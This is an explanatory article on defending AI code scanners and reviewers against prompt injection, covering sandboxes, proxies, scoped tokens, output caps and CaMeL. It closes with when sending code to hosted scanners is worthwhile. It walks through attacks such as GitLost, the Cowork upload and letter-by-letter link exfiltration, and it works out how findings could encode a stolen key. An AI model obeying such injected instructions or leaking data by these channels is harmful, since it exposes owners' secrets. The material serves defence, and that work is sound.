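Sending less code to a scanner limits what it can leak, but an attacker who steers the model can still try to steal whatever it receives. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together make such a theft easy: the agent has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate with the outside world.

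The theft fails if any one of these conditions is missing. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, an agent that reads only its owner's text never receives the attacker's instructions, and an agent that can't send data out can't pass the attacker any passwords it collects. Microsoft recommends a similar test, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which a workflow should never combine all three capabilities. Microsoft's version also counts making changes, such as editing code, as outside communication.

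A scanner always has private data because it reads the code. Even in a public repository, the scanning job may hold keys, and the findings describe unfixed flaws. The scanner usually also reads text from outsiders, in pull requests and copied libraries. The remaining condition for data theft is a way to send data out, which Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, considers by far the easiest to restrict without making an agent much less useful. A scanner still has to send code to a model and deliver findings to people, so its owner can't remove every connection. The owner can control those two, block the others, and keep secrets where the agent can't reach them.

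### Secrets outside the agent's reach

GitHub designed Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in CI pipelines, on the assumption that an agent will try to read and send things it shouldn't. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), the agent runs in its own container, which holds no secrets. An agent that compiles or tests code still needs the programs installed on the machine, so GitHub gives the container a read-only view of the machine's files and places empty folders over selected paths. A secret in a folder that isn't covered would still be readable.

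Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns that an agent with a read-only copy of the code folder can't change files but can still read a settings file full of passwords. It lists ten kinds of file to remove or clean first, including cloud credentials and private keys, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. These steps don't help with a password typed into a source file, so the owner has to redact it or, better, replace it.

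The model key is harder to remove, because the scanner can't call the model without it. GitHub and Anthropic both use a proxy outside the agent's container. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key, and the proxy adds the key, forwards the request to the model API and returns the answer. With this setup, the commands in Comment and Control would have found no model key.

The proxy has to keep the key out of the agent's reach. OpenAI's Codex GitHub Action also uses a proxy, but runs it on the same machine as the agent. OpenAI warns that even in a read-only sandbox, Codex could read the key if it can reach the memory of running programs, and advises owners to remove the agent's administrator rights or run it under an account with few permissions. On GitHub's Windows machines, the action works only in a mode that OpenAI calls "unsafe" and recommends only for fully trusted prompts,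 so a reviewer that reads strangers' pull requests shouldn't run there.

A proxy also doesn't stop an attacker from making the agent use the model while the job runs. Isbarov and colleagues tested defenses for pull-request reviewers and found that only refusing to review outsiders' work stopped the attack that ran up the owner's model bill. A spending limit on the key caps this loss.

### Closing the network

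The strictest setting is no network access. When Codex runs in OpenAI's cloud, the machine can use the internet during setup to install the program's dependencies, and the customer's configured secrets are available. Before the agent starts work and can read hostile text, OpenAI removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off internet access.

This order protects secrets only if the setup phase runs no code that an outsider wrote. Installing a package can run code that its author chose. If a pull request adds a malicious package and the setup phase installs it, the attacker's code may run while the network and the secrets are still available, much as CodeRabbit's checker ran an outsider's extension. Setup should therefore install only the dependencies listed in the version of the project that the owner has already accepted.

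Anthropic describes an equivalent setup for companies that run their own agents, in which the container has no network connection, only a local channel to a proxy that decides where each request may go. How much this slows the agent depends on how strongly the owner isolates it. Ordinary containers share the core of the operating system with the machine they run on, so a flaw in that core could let the agent out. gVisor, a tool that adds a protective layer between the two, doesn't slow pure computation, but Anthropic says it makes programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. A scanner reads many files, so the slowdown could be noticeable, although waiting for the model probably takes longer. Small virtual machines, which each run their own operating system, can start in under an eighth of a second.

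Some scans need a connection, for example to install a missing library before testing a suspected flaw. Owners then usually make a list of approved domains. OpenAI (2026) applies such a policy to Codex, the coding agent its own engineers use. Codex can reach expected addresses without approval, needs approval for unfamiliar domains, and can't reach the text-sharing site Pastebin. Its web searches return OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so they don't contact live sites.

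An approved domain can still carry data to an attacker, as the attack that used Hugging Face's download counts showed. Willison collects other examples:

- **An attacker's account on an approved service.** Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own API. Researchers at the security company PromptArmor injected instructions that included their own API key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the researchers' account.
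- **An expired domain.** Salesforce's agent trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed. Researchers registered it and received customer data there.
- **A badly chosen default.** Google's coding tool Antigravity had pre-approved a site where anyone can create a page that records incoming requests.

The Cowork attack matters most for scanners because every scanner needs access to a model API. A proxy can block it by discarding any key the agent supplies, adding the owner's key, and accepting only requests for model answers. An upload would then fail, or at worst end up in the owner's account.

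Lists of approved domains also have technical gaps. Anthropic's sandbox checks the name of the site a program requests but doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so a program may be able to name an approved site and reach another one behind the same service. OpenAI's list has a related weakness, and OpenAI tells customers who expect hostile domain records to add a control at a lower level of the network. Allowing no domains is simpler for a pull-request reviewer that doesn't run the code.

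### Tokens that open one repository

A read-only token prevents the agent from changing the code, and a short lifetime limits how long a thief can use the token. Neither stops an attacker from making the agent read more than it needs during the job, so the owner also has to limit which repositories the token can access.

InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes GitLost, an attack that the security company Noma found against GitHub's Agentic Workflows. Noma put instructions in a public issue, and when the workflow processed the issue, the agent copied private information into a public comment. The workflow's token could read other repositories in the organization, including a private one. GitHub had separated reading from writing, but that didn't prevent the leak because the workflow was supposed to post comments.

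Noma's researchers say that no change to GitHub's code can fix the flaw, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Owners can still prevent the theft by giving an agent that reads public issues a token for the public repository alone, which leaves the agent with nothing private to post. But a scanner restricted in this way can't trace data from one repository to another, a feature that Anthropic advertises for Claude Security. An owner who wants this feature should run those scans separately, on code that strangers can't edit, and keep the results private.

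Microsoft also recommends a separate key for each workflow and alerts for unusual use, such as requests from a new address. These measures reduce the damage after a theft. GitHub's installation tokens expire after an hour, but that is enough time to copy a repository.

### A reader that cannot write

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once a model has read untrusted text, the system around it must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current language models, so each of their six designs gives up some flexibility.

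In the "map-reduce" design, a separate model without tools reads each document. For example, if an agent has to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no, and the agent emails the files marked yes. A hostile file can cause a model to mark it as an invoice, but it can't affect how the models treat other files or cause the agent to send anything else.

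A scanner could work the same way, with one model for each file and an ordinary program to merge the results. Instructions hidden in a library could then corrupt only the findings for that library. But the scanner would miss flaws that span several files, such as the web page that never checks who owns an invoice. Giving each model a fixed bundle of related files, selected by a conventional analysis program, lets the scanner find some of these flaws while limiting the influence of hostile text to its own bundle.

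Another design from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues uses two models. One plans the work and has tools but never sees untrusted text, and the other reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program carries values between them. The planning model might refer to a result only as a named variable, and the program inserts the real value when it carries out an action. For a coding agent, they suggest that the planner should see outside code only as a formal list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, so the agent would lose the documentation and examples. A scanner has to show the code to the model that looks for flaws, but it can hide the code from whichever model or program decides what to post.

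GitHub applies part of this idea in Agentic Workflows. The agent can read from GitHub but can only propose changes, which the system holds until the agent has finished. A program that doesn't use a language model then rejects types of change the owner hasn't allowed, enforces the owner's limits on the number of changes, such as three new pull requests per run, and removes web addresses and recognizable secrets. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, another job looks for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code before anything goes out. Filters like these can't be the only defense, because an attacker can keep rewording or disguising an attack until one version gets through. For this reason, Willison calls catching 95% of attacks a failing grade.

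OpenAI's example CI reviewer also separates reading from posting, but its posting job publishes whatever Codex wrote, which could include a disguised secret.

### How much a short finding can carry

A posting program can narrow the comment by accepting only fixed fields and rejecting free text. Suppose that a finding consists of a file, a line number, a category of flaw and a severity, and that the program lets the model choose only from existing values. For a project with 500 files of 1,000 lines each, 50 categories and 4 severities, the number of possible findings is

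500 × 1,000 × 50 × 4 = 100,000,000

An attacker who controls the model can agree in advance on what each of these findings means, like the entries in a code book. The information in one choice, measured in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options:

log₂(100,000,000) ≈ 26.6 bits

A cloud key of 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, holds 40 × 6 = 240 bits. Ten ordinary-looking findings can carry about 266 bits, so they could encode the whole key. Sorting the findings before posting them would remove the information in their order, about 22 bits, but the remaining 244 bits would still be enough for the key.

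Limiting a scan to two findings helps, because the scan then carries only about 53 bits and the attacker needs five scans to get the key. The program can also require each finding to refer to a line that the pull request changes. If the request changes 200 lines, only 40,000 findings are possible, and each carries about 15.3 bits.

| What the program lets through | Most it can carry per scan | Scans needed for a 240-bit key |
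|---|---|---|
| 500 characters of free text | About 3,000 bits | 1 |
| Ten findings, anywhere in the project | About 266 bits | 1 |
| Two findings, anywhere in the project | About 53 bits | 5 |
| Two findings, on 200 changed lines | About 31 bits | 8 |
| A single pass or fail | 1 bit | 240 |

These are upper limits, because a model without tools might make mistakes when converting the key into line numbers. A simpler encoding, with one line number for each character, would be easier but would need 40 findings. Still, a cap alone only slows the theft, because an attacker who can open pull requests freely can start many scans, and five pull requests in an afternoon wouldn't look strange in a busy project.

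Attackers have used this kind of channel. In July 2026, Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Claude's tool for reading web pages. The tool could visit only addresses that the user had typed, that its search tool had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already visited. Paul's site asked Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, and Claude spelled out the user's name, city and employer. Each choice among 26 links carries about 4.7 bits. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

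Fixed output formats limit how much data a scanner can send out, and it can't leak secrets that are kept out of the scanning job. The owner can't keep the code out, but code is much larger than a key. A file with 1,000 lines of 40 characters each contains 320,000 bits. An attacker using two findings per scan would need about 6,000 scans to copy it, or perhaps a quarter of that with good compression, and would give up or attract attention long before then.

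The restriction also makes findings less useful to engineers, because a category and a line number don't explain how an attack would work. A repository owner could post only the fixed fields on a public pull request and keep the model's explanation where only maintainers can read it. That would also keep the details of an unfixed flaw from the public. The restriction matters less in a private repository, because an outsider who hid instructions in a library can't read the comments.

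### Tracking where data came from

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL, which extends the two-model design. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program before either model reads untrusted text, so hostile text can't add steps. The program might fetch a document, ask the model without tools to extract an address, and send an email there. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source. Before an action, it checks the labels against the owner's rules and refuses if, for example, the action would send a value from a confidential file to someone who may not read that file.

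A rule of this kind would have stopped GitLost, because the text from the private repository would have carried a label and the system would have refused to put it in a public comment. In March 2026, GitHub planned controls based on whether a repository is public and what role an author has in it. GitHub now lists a filter that removes untrusted content before the agent sees it, but an agent that reviews strangers' pull requests needs to read that content.

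CaMeL blocks almost every attack in tests, but the share of tasks it completes varies widely by model and area. The tests use AgentDojo, whose simulated tasks cover areas such as banking and travel. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reprints the results that CaMeL's developers reported. With OpenAI's o4-mini, one of 963 attacks succeeded, and CaMeL completed 63% to 81% of the tasks, depending on the area. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three areas and 1.4% in travel.

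Other researchers got worse results with CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the study's own system completed 59. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a score of zero for CaMeL on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark, and suggests that CaMeL can't handle tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds along the way. Both groups of researchers proposed competing systems, so they had reason to show CaMeL's weaknesses. The second study's explanation is still convincing, because a program written in advance can't plan for unexpected findings.

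Whether this matters depends on how the scanner works. A pull-request reviewer can follow a fixed program that fetches the changed files, has a model examine them, and posts the result. An agent that explores a large codebase chooses the next file based on what it found in the last one. With CaMeL, the agent would either lose that freedom or need a program so general that it hardly restricts the agent.

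*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) identifies three gaps in CaMeL's protection. It trusts the first prompt completely, it doesn't stop an attacker from altering the content of an output, and data can leak through side channels, such as how long a step takes. The first gap matters when a tool puts untrusted text in that prompt. Claude Code Security Review copied the pull request's title into its prompt, and if a tool did the same with CaMeL, the attacker's text would help determine the plan. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), most mechanisms for tracking data allow at least one bit to leak per run, because an observer can see whether the program finished.

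### Asking a person

Many agents ask their user for permission before a risky step, but a large test suggests that people rarely notice a dangerous request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a prepared environment. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. They weren't working on their own projects and may have cared less than an owner would, but Claude Code's real users approve 97% of requests.

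Anthropic ran the study to justify replacing most of these requests with a classifier that checks each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Separately, the AI safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks meant to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. The miss rate should be lower in ordinary use because Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, but a determined attacker on GitHub would also look for weaknesses.

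Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models of the time with the classifier on. The classifier can have contributed little to that result, because attacks on the newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. Also, Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Willison doubts that any such classifier could recognize a project whose documentation tells the agent to run a harmless-sounding setup program that steals data. An agent without a network connection would send nothing out even if it ran that program.

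Human approval works better when people have a real decision to make. Claude Code's users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. A scanner's owner could therefore ask for approval only at rare, important points, such as before publishing a finding or running a review for a new contributor. Isbarov and colleagues note that a maintainer who refuses to run the review prevents the attack but leaves the contribution unreviewed, while one who agrees restores the full risk. Approval works best as an extra check on a scanner that would be safe enough without it.

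### The controls on one pull-request review

These measures split the reviewer into separate parts. An ordinary program collects the changed code, leaves out the title and any hidden comments, and takes the standing instruction files from the project's main branch so that the pull request can't supply its own. A model with no shell and no network reads the code, and a proxy adds the key to its requests. A checking program accepts only findings in the fixed format, up to the cap. A small job then publishes them, using a token that can only post comments.

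The table follows Comment and Control from start to finish and gives the control that interrupts each step.

| Step in the attack | Control that stops it | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider opens a pull request with instructions in the title | A maintainer approves each run for outsiders | The maintainer approves a request with well-hidden instructions |
| The tool copies the title into the prompt | The tool leaves the title out and strips hidden comments | Instructions in the code itself reach the model |
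| The model follows them and runs commands | The model has no shell | The model writes a misleading review |
| The commands find the model key and the GitHub token | The proxy holds the key, and the reading job has no token | The model reads a secret that is in the code |
| The tool posts the stolen values | The checking program accepts two findings in a fixed format | About 53 bits leave with each scan |
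| The attacker uses the credentials elsewhere | Tokens open one repository and expire quickly | The attacker uses a token before it expires |

An owner who can make only a few of these changes should remove the shell and the secrets first. The other controls guard against mistakes in making these two changes, such as Anthropic leaving a file reader outside its sandbox.

Each restriction also prevents some useful work. In Isbarov and colleagues' tests, limiting tools, removing instruction files, not saving credentials and filtering for trusted authors together stopped all nine attacks, but the reviewer then completed only three of the five ordinary tasks. A reviewer without a shell can't run the project's tests or reproduce a flaw. Teams that need these checks can run them later, on code that a maintainer has accepted, in a container with no network access.

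None of these controls stops an attacker from getting the model to overlook a vulnerability. Isbarov and colleagues also tested a reviewer that could give advice but not merge code, and all four attacks on its judgment still worked. A clean review of a stranger's code is weak evidence that the code is safe, so a rule-based scanner, which doesn't follow instructions in comments, should check the same change.

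## When is the exposure worth accepting?

Even a tightly restricted scanner has to read the code, and it produces a list of flaws that someone could steal. In return, the owner gets a chance to fix those flaws before an attacker uses them. Maintainers' accounts from 2026 describe a large benefit for some projects and a modest one for others.

### What maintainers confirmed

The biggest confirmed gain comes from the Firefox browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that a single release fixed 271 security bugs found by the model. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. One bug found in the effort was 20 years old, and another had escaped years of fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April,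 compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

Mozilla had tried older models, but they raised too many false alarms. It credits the improvement to better models and to software that makes the model back up each suspected bug with a runnable test. The figure of 271 counts only bugs that Mozilla fixed, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate. Mozilla also assumes that attackers could exploit certain memory errors, without checking each one.

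The file-transfer tool curl provides better evidence on false alarms because its lead developer, Stenberg, publishes the team's verdicts. Stenberg (2026) covered a scan by Anthropic's Mythos in May, his June 12 newsletter covered a week's work by the security company Trail of Bits with OpenAI, and his *curl on OSS-Scanner* covered Anthropic's free service in November.

| Scan of curl | Issues reported | Confirmed vulnerabilities | The rest |
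|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May | 5 | 1, low severity | 3 false alarms and 1 ordinary bug |
| Trail of Bits, June | 22 | 1 by June 12 | 21 other issues |
| OSS Scanner, November | 45 | 5, all low severity | 36 ordinary bugs, 3 that were not bugs, and 1 that was wrong |

In the November batch, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but thinks they classify too many bugs as vulnerabilities.

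A count of findings can also obscure a serious one. In September, Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find what Stenberg calls one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. It could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer that was uploading a file to it. Stenberg thinks a successful attack is unlikely, but the team released the fix two weeks early.

Vendors' totals need more care. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software as of November 2. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports and patched 629.

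The severity ratings are less reliable. Anthropic reported in May that reviewers confirmed 62.4% of Claude's 1,752 high or critical ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude put 91.5% of them in the top two severity levels, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A customer can probably expect most reports to describe something real, and about four in ten high or critical ratings to be lowered.

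Rule-based tools can miss flaws that a model finds. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) describes a test on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Language models found three of the four, while the free edition of Semgrep, a widely used rule-based scanner, found none. Four flaws are a small sample, and custom rules might have done better. The vendor Cycode's AI scanner caught all six known flaws in its test, including two missing permission checks, but Cycode had used those six cases to build the tool. According to Smith (2026), in *Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow*, Cycode's technical chief said the result shows that the scanner can find such flaws, but not how often it does.

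### Where the advice differs

Mozilla advises anyone who builds software to start scanning now. Stenberg argues that a project without AI analyzers gives attackers time to find its flaws first. Attackers have similar tools, and finding flaws is getting faster and cheaper. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) reports that the security company Forescout found 99 vulnerabilities in embedded network software in 90 hours, a job it estimated would otherwise have taken nine months. Anthropic, which sells scans, forecasts that AI will favor defenders within two years.

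However, Firefox and curl are open source. Mozilla and Stenberg risked no confidential code by scanning, so their advice doesn't settle whether a company with private code should accept the exposure.

Government security agencies accept hosted scanners on conditions. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (June 2026) recommends a sandbox, a dedicated account with minimal permissions, and ideally access only to test or development environments. It warns that a hosted service may send source code to the vendor, and tells organizations to check their legal and contractual duties. It also advises reviewing an AI supplier's security and privacy documents, including where the supplier keeps data and whose models it uses. The UK's NCSC also lists retention, location and legal jurisdiction as points to check, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.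 Agencies from the US, Australia and partner countries urge organizations not to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data, TechTarget reports. These summaries and guidelines don't require an outside audit, but a cautious customer should still ask for one because it can't check deletion itself.

Others want confidential code to stay in-house. *Got Local?*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, argues that a local model turns confidentiality "from a contractual hope into a physical fact". In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, AISLE founder Stanislav Fort promotes his company's scanner as able to run on machines with no outside connection.

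In *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defense think tank RUSI, Aybars Tuncdogan favors the best commercial tools wherever the sensitivity of the work allows, and local or nationally controlled models for highly sensitive code. Tuncdogan worries about the provider's security, and also that a merger, a price rise or an export rule could cut off access or change who holds the code.

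### What the disagreement turns on

A rough inequality separates the questions. Leaving aside the cost of the scan itself, scanning is worthwhile if

f × p × H > q × K

Here *p* is the chance that someone exploits a flaw in the code within a year, *H* is the harm the exploit would cause, and *f* is the share of that risk the scan removes. The chance that scanning exposes the code within the same year is *q*, and the harm from that exposure is *K*.

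Suppose, using invented figures, *p* is 5% and *f* is 40%, so the scan saves 2% of *H*. If exposure would do a fifth as much harm as an exploited flaw, the scan is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 10%. If exposure would do ten times as much harm, *q* has to be below 0.2%.

Nobody has good figures for *p* or *q*. Digital Watch reports an NCSC estimate of more than 40,000 public software vulnerability entries in 2025. The US agency CISA recorded about 400 newly exploited vulnerabilities that year, and attackers had used only about 40 of those before anyone else knew of them. The average unknown flaw therefore seems unlikely to be exploited, but these counts mostly leave out flaws in companies' own web applications, which rarely get public entries. Dragos caught thieves at three inference providers but could not say how often an ordinary request leaks. For a service that anyone on the internet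 can probe, an exploited flaw is probably more likely than a leak, because a thief at a provider has to notice one customer among thousands.

*K* depends on how much source code helps an attacker once passwords have been removed from it. The UK government's guidance on publishing code, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, concludes that the advantage is usually incremental compared with unpatched weaknesses and slow repairs. Attackers can probe a running service or study a compiled program without the source. NHS England acted on the opposite view, closing public repositories after it received vulnerability reports through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for Mythos. *Open by Default After AI*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, calls that decision wrong.

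The government's conclusion only partly applies to private code. It depends on teams having kept internal addresses, administrator pages and security thresholds out of the repository. Private repositories often contain all of these, because nobody expected outsiders to read the code. Removing the passwords therefore doesn't make a private codebase as safe to leak as one that its developers prepared for publication. The officials also expect AI to make source code more useful to attackers.

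The quality of the models an organization can run itself determines how much *f* falls when it keeps its code in-house. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow security tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. It is harder to judge whether that is enough for scanning. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, from AISLE, reports that small open-weight models recovered much of the analysis behind Mythos's showcase vulnerabilities. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes a less favorable test. When Semgrep gave several models the whole file, none found the flaw, and when it gave them only the faulty function, none identified the main problem reliably. The models succeeded reliably when the prompt explained how the flaw worked. Both companies sell scanning products, but the difference between their tests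 shows that much of the work is finding the right place to look.

Running models in-house also takes staff time. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports many false alarms from small local models, which took 30 to 90 seconds per file. At that speed, one model needs two to six hours for the study's 224 files. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that a cheaper model can raise the total cost if people have to check more false candidates.

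A company that can run a model itself should compare the outside scan with an in-house scan rather than no scan. If the in-house scan removes 30% of the risk in the example and the outside scan removes 40%, sending the code out reduces expected harm by only another 0.5% of *H*. If exposure is a fifth as harmful as an exploited flaw, the outside scan is worthwhile only if *q* is below 2.5%, compared with 10% when the alternative is no scan.

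### A public open-source project

The code of a public project isn't confidential, so sending it to a provider exposes nothing new. This is why the UK government began its pilot with public repositories. The government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that nine organizations found 407 weaknesses in a month, at a cost of £13,000 in model use. Some were already known, and the teams fixed all the critical ones.

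One of those critical flaws shows the main exposure here. An outsider could post a specially structured comment on a pull request and make an old GitHub workflow run their own code with access to the workflow's tokens. A project that adds an AI reviewer with a similar trigger and a model key could create the same kind of hole. Maintainers can avoid this by using a service such as OSS Scanner, which clones the code and scans it elsewhere, so the project's pipeline needs no model key. If they want a reviewer in the pipeline, they should give it no access to a shell or secrets.

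Unfixed findings are the other exposure. Since October 26, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public because its maintainers can't keep up with them in private. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit the flaws, and keeps high and critical reports private. Findings in public code don't stay secret anyway, since anyone can run a similar scan. But a ready-made report still saves an attacker work, so maintainers should give OSS Scanner an encryption key for its emails, though The Hacker News lists the key as optional. They should also enroll only if someone has time to fix the reported flaws. More than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's fixes, and few projects have that many contributors.

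### An ordinary company's private code

For most companies, the running service and its customers' data are worth more than the source code. A booking website's code is useful to a thief, but a working cloud key found in it can give direct access to the customers' data. The main exposures are therefore the secrets in the repository, the scanner's standing access and the list of unfixed flaws.

This company should usually scan, using a hosted product or its own key, under business terms that rule out training. It should replace the secrets first and restrict who can read the findings. The NCSC suggests starting with systems that outsiders can reach, which also limits how much code leaves the company at first. A company that scans only a few times a year can withdraw the scanner's access between scans.

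A company with a long list of known, unpatched flaws should work through that list before it scans. The NCSC warns that finding more vulnerabilities can leave an organization worse off if it can't manage and fix them. In the inequality, *f* is close to zero for such a company, but its exposure is the same as for a company that fixes everything.

The company also can't waive the terms of its suppliers' licenses or its duties to the people whose data it holds. Test files sometimes contain real customers' records, and EU data protection law requires a written contract with any provider that processes them on the company's behalf. The company has to settle these points before the scan, because deleting a log afterward doesn't undo the disclosure.

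### Code under a legal duty

For code under export control, client confidentiality or trade-secret protection, the main exposure is the transfer to the provider. Sending the code can break the rules even if the provider stores nothing and is never breached. Zero data retention shortens the exposure but doesn't give the customer permission to send the code.

The duties work differently:

- **Export control.** US rules treat releasing controlled source code to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. The owner needs to know who at the provider could read a prompt and where the servers are, or needs a license.
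- **Client confidentiality.** A contractor can't waive a duty that it owes to a client. It needs the client's consent, unless the agreement already allows such a subcontractor.
- **Trade secrets.** The law protects a secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it. Disclosure under a confidentiality contract usually doesn't end the protection, but an opponent in court could use a scan under consumer terms as evidence of carelessness.

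An in-house model is the natural default here, run on a machine with no outside connection and with its findings stored under the same restrictions as the code. The owner should expect it to miss some flaws and keep rule-based scanners and human reviewers on the most important parts. If a client or regulator approves an outside provider, the owner can send a separate copy containing only the approved code. For organizations with both ordinary and sensitive code, Tuncdogan suggests a routing system that would send ordinary work to the best commercial model and keep sensitive work on local ones. The system has to classify the code before any agent opens a file, because agents also read outside the folders they are asked to scan.
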